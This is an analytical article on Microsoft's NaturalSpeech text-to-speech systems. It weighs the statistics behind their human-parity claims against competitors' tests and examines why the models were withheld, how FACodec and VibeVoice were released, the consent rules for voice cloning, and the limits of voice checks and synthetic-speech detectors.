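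The result on VCTK, a set of sentences read by 108 speakers, looks more impressive. Listeners preferred the synthetic speech by 0.30, a margin too large to attribute to chance under the same assumptions. But the recordings were probably part of the reason. A speech recogniser got 9.49% of words wrong on the real VCTK clips and 6.99% on NaturalSpeech 2's versions. Shen and colleagues suggested the difference might come from background noise and from a recogniser that had not been adapted to VCTK. Listeners may have preferred cleaner audio rather than a more human delivery. NaturalSpeech 2 also matched the sample voice less closely on VCTK, scoring 3.20 for similarity (SMOS) against 3.86 for genuine recordings of the same speakers. On LibriSpeech the scores were close, at 3.28 and 3.33. Only six judges rated similarity, on ten utterances per set.

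Ju and colleagues made the stronger claim that NaturalSpeech 3 was the first system to reach human-level quality on LibriSpeech, a multi-speaker dataset. They did not apply the 2022 test, but cited several measures on which the system came close to recordings or exceeded them, including CMOS, SMOS, word error rate and UTMOS, a program that predicts MOS. The CMOS score was -0.08 with a margin of error of 0.13, which is too imprecise to distinguish equality with recordings from a true gap of 0.19, the same gap that had disqualified VITS two years earlier.

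On RAVDESS, where actors speak with strong emotion, NaturalSpeech 3's score of -0.17 falls outside the simple margin of 0.13. Ju and colleagues called this "close to the ground-truth recording", but it would probably have failed the 2022 standard. If the 20 utterances were split between the two test sets, the margin rises to 0.18 and the result is inconclusive.

The similarity scores also need careful reading. NaturalSpeech 3 scored higher than real speech, with an SMOS of 4.01 against 3.85 on LibriSpeech and 4.72 against 4.42 on RAVDESS. This can happen because listeners compare each clip with a short sample, and people don't speak in quite the same way from one recording to the next. A system that closely imitates the sample's pitch and pace can beat a genuine second recording. The scores are evidence of good copying, but *DiTTo-TTS* (2024), which presents a competing system, reports that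 NaturalSpeech 3 sometimes sounded unnatural because it followed the sample's intonation too closely.

The predicted MOS adds little evidence. NaturalSpeech 3 scored 4.30 on UTMOS and the recordings scored 4.14, but a program trained to imitate human ratings probably can't reliably rank a system above human speech. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a paper on how researchers should evaluate TTS, that such predictors are often inconsistent, get worse on unfamiliar kinds of audio and usually come with no margin of error. Jinyu Li of Microsoft co-wrote *Position* and also worked on NaturalSpeech 3.

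### Version 2, a year later

The 2024 paper also casts doubt on the 2023 result. In its LibriSpeech test, human recordings scored +0.08 relative to NaturalSpeech 3, and NaturalSpeech 2 scored -0.18. The difference between these scores puts NaturalSpeech 2 about 0.26 below the recordings, while the 2023 paper reported a gap of 0.04.

This comparison is indirect, since listeners compared each of them with NaturalSpeech 3 rather than with each other. Subtracting one score from the other may not give the gap listeners would report in a direct comparison, but it came close in Tan and colleagues' experiments. FastSpeech 2 scored 0.30 below recordings and NaturalSpeech 0.01 below, which implies a gap of 0.29 between the two systems, and the measured gap was 0.33. For the other three older systems, the error was 0.04 or less. Subtraction is therefore a reasonable rough guide, at least when the tests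 are large.

The two papers also differ in their training data and test sentences, and both tests were small. Ju and colleagues list the 2024 version of NaturalSpeech 2 as trained on Librilight, while the 2023 version was trained on Multilingual LibriSpeech, a different collection of audiobook recordings. If the two 2024 scores each have a margin of 0.13, the margin on their difference is about 0.18, so the true gap could be between 0.08 and 0.44. That still suggests that NaturalSpeech 2 fell short of recordings. Ju and colleagues evidently thought so too, since they described version 3 as the first to reach human level on this set.

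### Tests by competitors

The most direct outside challenge to the first NaturalSpeech came from *StyleTTS 2* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2023), a Columbia University paper that compared its own system with NaturalSpeech on LJSpeech. Listeners preferred StyleTTS 2 by 1.07 points (p < 0.000001). They also preferred it to human recordings, by 0.28 points (p = 0.021).

These preferences were measured on a scale from -6 to +6, twice as wide as Microsoft's. If listeners used the two scales in proportion, the preferences would be about 0.54 and 0.14 on Microsoft's scale. The difference would put NaturalSpeech about 0.4 below recordings, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's result of -0.01.

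There are good reasons to be cautious about that figure. Microsoft had not made NaturalSpeech public, so Li and colleagues obtained 20 demo samples from its author. They doubled the number of raters, but extra raters cannot make 20 sentences represent a whole test set. They also did not compare NaturalSpeech with recordings directly, and they were testing a rival to their own system. On the other hand, authors usually choose demo samples that flatter their system, which makes the size of NaturalSpeech's loss more surprising. The safest conclusion is that a system can match recordings in one test and still lose clearly to another system in a different one, so "human-level" was not the upper limit of what listeners would prefer.

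Li and colleagues' MOS test shows how much the set-up affects the scores. Its raters heard the competing versions together and could give half points. VITS scored 3.34 and recordings 3.81, a gap of 0.47, compared with the 0.03 that Tan and colleagues had found on the same dataset. Li and colleagues also tested texts from books outside LJSpeech that the same narrator had recorded. On these, JETS, another TTS system, fell from 3.57 to 3.21, while recordings fell only from 3.81 to 3.70. The test did not include NaturalSpeech, so its performance on new material remains unknown, but the drop for JETS shows that results on one test set may not carry over to another.

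*DiTTo-TTS*, a later paper, compared its own system with NaturalSpeech 2 and 3 on demo clips from RAVDESS. Listeners rated the new system 0.40 CMOS points above NaturalSpeech 3 and 1.07 above NaturalSpeech 2. This result calls for the same caution, because the developer was testing its own product on a handful of demo clips.

### What counts as human?

Li and colleagues suggested that listeners may prefer StyleTTS 2 to a real person on LJSpeech because its recordings are short pieces cut from audiobooks. A reader's emphasis can depend on the previous sentence, so it may sound odd when heard alone, while a neutral synthetic reading sounds fine. StyleTTS 2 only tied with recordings on VCTK (-0.02, p = 0.63), whose sentences have no story around them, and they took this as support for the explanation. LibriSpeech also comes from audiobooks, so the claim for NaturalSpeech 3 has the same weakness.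 Longer passages would be a stricter test because they would restore the context for the human reader's emphasis and expose a synthetic voice that repeats the same intonation.

Paired comparison also has limits. Yang and colleagues accept that listeners now often cannot tell synthetic speech from human speech, but argue that neither MOS nor CMOS is sensitive or consistent enough. Ratings shift with the listener's biases and mood, the playback equipment and how the question is framed. The researchers want better calibration of raters and tighter controls, which are expensive.

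An average preference of zero also does not mean that listeners can't tell the difference. Suppose every listener can identify the synthetic clip, but half prefer its smoothness and score it +1, while the other half prefer the irregularities of a human voice and score it -1. The average is 0, the Wilcoxon test finds no significant difference, and the system meets the 2022 definition. Tan and colleagues called NaturalSpeech "statistically indistinguishable" from recordings, which is accurate for the scores but easy to misread as a statement about what people can hear.

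Finding out whether listeners can tell synthetic speech from a human recording requires asking them whether a clip is human. *Audio Turing Test* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese TTS, is named for this approach. Microsoft's CMOS tests instead asked listeners which clip they preferred. Li and colleagues came closer to asking the direct question in their MOS test of StyleTTS 2. They warned raters that some clips might be synthetic and defined naturalness to include whether the speech seemed to come from a human source. StyleTTS 2 scored 3.83 and the human reader 3.81.

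## Did Microsoft withhold the models, and for what reasons?

Microsoft published papers and audio samples for all three NaturalSpeech systems, but not a complete working copy of any of them. Press coverage has attributed this to fear of voice spoofing. The researchers warned about spoofing when they presented versions 2 and 3, but gave no reason for withholding the models. They made one important part of version 3 public.

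| System | Misuse warning | Code and weights released | Reason given for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalSpeech (2022) | None in the paper's conclusion | None | None |
| NaturalSpeech 2 (2023) | Impersonation and fooling voice identification | None | None |
| NaturalSpeech 3 (2024) | The same | FACodec, the codec | None |

### Version 1: a promise to customers

Tan and colleagues ended the 2022 preprint with plans for more expressive voices and longer passages, and did not discuss misuse there. Their system was less risky than its successors because it could speak only in the voice of the one reader in its training data. Anyone who wanted to imitate another person would have had to retrain it on recordings of that person, probably many hours of them.

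Microsoft intended to sell the technology. In *New technical research is advancing Azure's Neural Text-to-Speech service* (2022), a blog post published the month after the preprint, it wrote that it would ship the innovations to its Azure speech service "for all voices that we support moving forward". Later in the post, it more cautiously described this as the next thing to work on.

It is unclear whether Microsoft followed through. The company does not appear to have announced any Azure voice as based on NaturalSpeech. According to the author biography on the bookseller Alibris' *Xu Tan* page, Tan transferred many research projects to Azure's speech service, but the biography does not make clear whether NaturalSpeech was one of them.

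### Versions 2 and 3: warnings without a decision

NaturalSpeech 2 could copy a stranger's voice, and the researchers began to write about misuse. In April 2023 Shen and colleagues warned of "speaker mimicking and voice spoofing", which they changed in a later version of the preprint to "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker". Both phrasings cover much the same dangers of fooling a security system that recognises people by voice and fooling a human listener.

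Shen and colleagues repeated the later wording in an ethics statement on the project page. They added that they had assumed in their experiments that the user agreed to be the target speaker. If the model were extended to unfamiliar speakers in the real world, they wrote, it should come with a procedure to confirm that the speaker approves and a model that detects synthetic speech.

The first point is weaker than it may sound, because Shen and colleagues assumed consent for the experiment. The test voices came from two public datasets, LibriSpeech and VCTK, and they did not describe asking the speakers for permission to clone their voices.

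A year later Ju and colleagues repeated the warning and the assumption almost word for word but changed the remedies. They left out the approval procedure, kept the call for a detector and added a system for reporting suspected misuse. They also wrote that the research was in line with Microsoft's responsible AI principles.

Both teams described what a safe deployment would need, but neither mentioned a decision to withhold the model. Each project page is marked "for research demonstration purposes only", but that label applies to the page and its samples and does not explain why there is nothing to download.

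Worry about misuse probably still influenced the decision, but other motives fit the facts equally well. Azure Speech helped develop all three systems and sells synthetic voices, so a free release could have competed with its product. The largest versions of NaturalSpeech 3 were also trained on 200,000 hours of internal recordings, which Microsoft may not have been allowed to use for a public model.

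### How the press supplied a reason

The Decoder's news article *Microsoft's NaturalSpeech 3 clones voices and emotions* reported that Microsoft was not releasing version 3, like version 2, "for security reasons". The article cited no statement from Microsoft giving this reason and went on to paraphrase the ethics statement, so The Decoder probably inferred the motive from that statement's warning. Its earlier article on version 2 reported only that Microsoft had not announced plans for a release.

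VALL-E 2, a voice-cloning system from June 2024, has probably added to the confusion. It belongs to a separate line of Microsoft research. Microsoft wrote on its *VALL-E Family* page that it currently had "no plans" to put VALL-E 2 into a product or "expand access to the public". It used the same sentence about VALL-E R, a related system, but that sentence does not appear on the project pages for NaturalSpeech 2 and 3.

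The headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* included the words "too dangerous to release, scientists say", which goes further than Microsoft did, even for VALL-E 2. Microsoft put the "no plans" sentence and a misuse warning in the same paragraph of its ethics statement, but did not say that the risk of misuse was the reason it had no plans. The inference is reasonable for VALL-E 2, since Microsoft at least announced that it was holding the system back, but there is less evidence for it in the case of NaturalSpeech.

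### FACodec, the part anyone can download

The developers of Amphion (2023), an open-source toolkit for generating speech and music, released FACodec's code and trained weights on 12 March 2024, days after the paper on version 3 appeared. Ju and colleagues announced the release on their project page. Two of them, Yuancheng Wang and Zhizheng Wu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, also work on Amphion, so the release came from the system's own researchers. The weights on Amphion's *naturalspeech3_facodec* page have an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

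FACodec can swap one speaker's timbre for another's, so the release gave the public a working voice converter. The example in Amphion's *FACodec* guide takes a few dozen lines of code and leaves out the acoustic-detail tokens, presumably because they retain traces of the original voice. Amphion's *FACodec for NaturalSpeech 3* offered voice conversion on a web page for people who don't write code.

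Someone can speak a sentence and have it come out in another person's voice, which is enough for the impersonation that Ju and colleagues warned about. In the researchers' own test, the words stayed clear and the voice match was close. The match was much poorer when Lee and colleagues converted emotional speech.

The missing part is the diffusion model that turns text into FACodec's tokens. Without it, the user has to supply a spoken version of every sentence. Fraud could still be automated, because any ordinary text-to-speech program can produce the speech and FACodec can then change the voice. The result would probably be less convincing than the full system's because the prosody would come from the text-to-speech program, not the person being imitated.

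The codec's release makes "for security reasons" hard to accept as a full explanation. The Decoder may have published its article before the codec came out, and releasing one component could have been a compromise between openness and caution. But researchers concerned above all about impersonation would have had good reason to hold back the voice converter too.

### Cloning as a controlled service

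Microsoft was also selling the capability. In November 2023, seven months after the NaturalSpeech 2 preprint, *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (Qinying Liao, 2023) announced a feature that lets businesses build apps where users can create synthetic versions of their own voices.

Microsoft launched two new models for the service in January 2024. In *Azure AI Speech launches new zero-shot TTS models for Personal Voice*, Qinying Liao (2024) listed NaturalSpeech 2, VALL-E and FoundationTTS among Microsoft's "state-of-the-art research models", but did not say that the new models used any of them. NaturalSpeech 2 may therefore have reached paying customers in some form, but Microsoft has not confirmed this.

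Customers have to register, and Microsoft admits only certain uses. For each voice, they must upload a recording in which the speaker acknowledges that the customer will create and use a synthetic copy of their voice. This is close to the approval procedure that Shen and colleagues had asked for. Microsoft can enforce these rules because the model runs on its servers, where it can refuse a request or close an account.

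Access widened over the next two years. Personal Voice became generally available in May 2024, but customers still had to apply to use it in their own products. *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech* (Bohan Li, 2025) described a model that needs 5 to 90 seconds of sample audio and speaks more than 100 languages and regional variants. Microsoft's terms require customers to disclose that the speech is synthetic and forbid impersonation. Neowin's *Microsoft's new AI voice model could be a deepfake game changer* still warned that more natural speech increased the risk of malicious use.

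In 2026 Microsoft presented another voice-cloning model. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2*, it clones a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio, works in 15 languages, has "built-in consent guardrails", and is available through Azure.

### What did withholding achieve?

The main argument for withholding the models is that Microsoft can enforce consent only on a model it controls. Rebuilding a working model from a published paper can also be difficult. When Ju and colleagues rebuilt Meta's Voicebox, their version copied voices much less closely than the original. They were experts with ample computing power, though they trained on different data. An outsider trying to rebuild NaturalSpeech 3 could have similar trouble.

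Microsoft's researchers did, however, publish a great deal. Their papers give the number of layers in each network, the learning rates and, for FACodec, the weight of every term in the loss. The main training sets, Multilingual LibriSpeech and Librilight, are public. Shen and colleagues trained version 2's diffusion model on 16 V100 GPUs, and Ju and colleagues trained version 3's on eight A100s, hardware that a well-funded university laboratory could match. Anyone reproducing the models would have lacked Microsoft's internal tools for transcribing the audio and aligning it with text, but open tools do the same jobs.

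Other developers built on this work. Amphion includes an implementation of NaturalSpeech 2, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists an independent project that has code for training FACodec and its voice converter, and weights that download automatically. MaskGCT, an open voice-cloning model released later in 2024, fills in masked tokens much as NaturalSpeech 3 does. Wang and Wu, the two researchers who worked on both NaturalSpeech 3 and Amphion, also co-authored MaskGCT.

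Withholding the complete models therefore probably delayed open systems of this kind by months rather than years. Such a delay has some value if banks and phone companies use it to prepare. But other groups were also working on the problem and would have solved it anyway.

### VibeVoice: release, then retreat

By contrast, Microsoft released the code and weights of *VibeVoice* (2025) on 25 August 2025, according to the repository's release log. The system generates up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers. By 4 September Microsoft had taken down the repository and the larger of the two models, which is built around a 7-billion-parameter language model. The next day it reopened the repository without the speech-generation code, saying it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it did not describe those uses.

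In this case, Microsoft publicly gave misuse as its reason within two weeks of the release. That makes its silence about NaturalSpeech harder to read as an unstated safety policy, although the cases differ because here Microsoft was withdrawing something people already had.

Microsoft later reworded its explanation. In a copy of the repository that another user preserved, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". That condition is very hard to meet for software that people run on their own computers. In the current version, Microsoft writes only that it has removed the code.

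The withdrawal was incomplete. An outside developer had saved the code about two days before Microsoft deleted it, and put copies of the code and models back online. Microsoft still links to the smaller model from its repository and hosts the files on its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page. The larger model is available from a non-Microsoft account, where the VibeVoice instructions show how to clone a voice by supplying a reference recording with the text.

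The conditions attached to that copy show how hard consent rules are to enforce once a model is public. Its notes forbid impersonation without "explicit, recorded consent", but the published instructions include no step to check for it. The developers also describe an audible disclaimer, a hidden watermark and a log of requests. A user who controls the code can try to remove the disclaimer and watermark, and a central log is of little use when the model runs on a private machine.

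Microsoft continued to release open speech models. In December 2025 it released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model for live speech, and added a selection of ready-made voices. In January 2026 it released a speech recogniser. By then anyone with suitable hardware could run a voice-cloning system at home, including one Microsoft had tried to withdraw.

### Can voice checks and detectors cope?

A voice-identification system typically converts each recording into a list of numbers, measures how similar two lists are and accepts the speaker if the score passes a threshold. Ju and colleagues computed their similarity score, Sim-O, with software built for this purpose, so their results offer some evidence about the spoofing they warned of. On average, NaturalSpeech 3 scored almost the same as real recordings, and NaturalSpeech 2 scored well below them.

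If the individual scores are spread about as widely for each system, a similarity threshold low enough to admit most genuine speakers would also admit most clips from NaturalSpeech 3, though fewer from NaturalSpeech 2. Similarity alone would then be a poor defence against the newer model. However, the test was small and used clean audiobook speech and one piece of software. A bank's system might compare voices differently, work with telephone audio and run a separate check for synthetic speech.

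The separate check is the detector that both teams called for, but neither reported building one or testing an existing one on its own output. Microsoft's published evidence concerns watermarks, which are easier to detect because the generator adds a signal for the detector to find. Bohan Li reported an average accuracy above 99.7% in detecting the Personal Voice watermark after various kinds of audio editing. That figure comes from Microsoft's own test and applies only to speech from its service, so it does not show whether a detector could recognise a clip from FACodec, or from a copy of VibeVoice whose user had removed the watermark.

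Withholding the models also makes detection research harder. Developers need many clips from a system to train and test a detector, but for NaturalSpeech 2 and 3, outsiders have only the demo samples and clips from reimplementations, which may leave different traces in the audio. Microsoft could have reduced this problem by publishing a large set of generated speech without the models.
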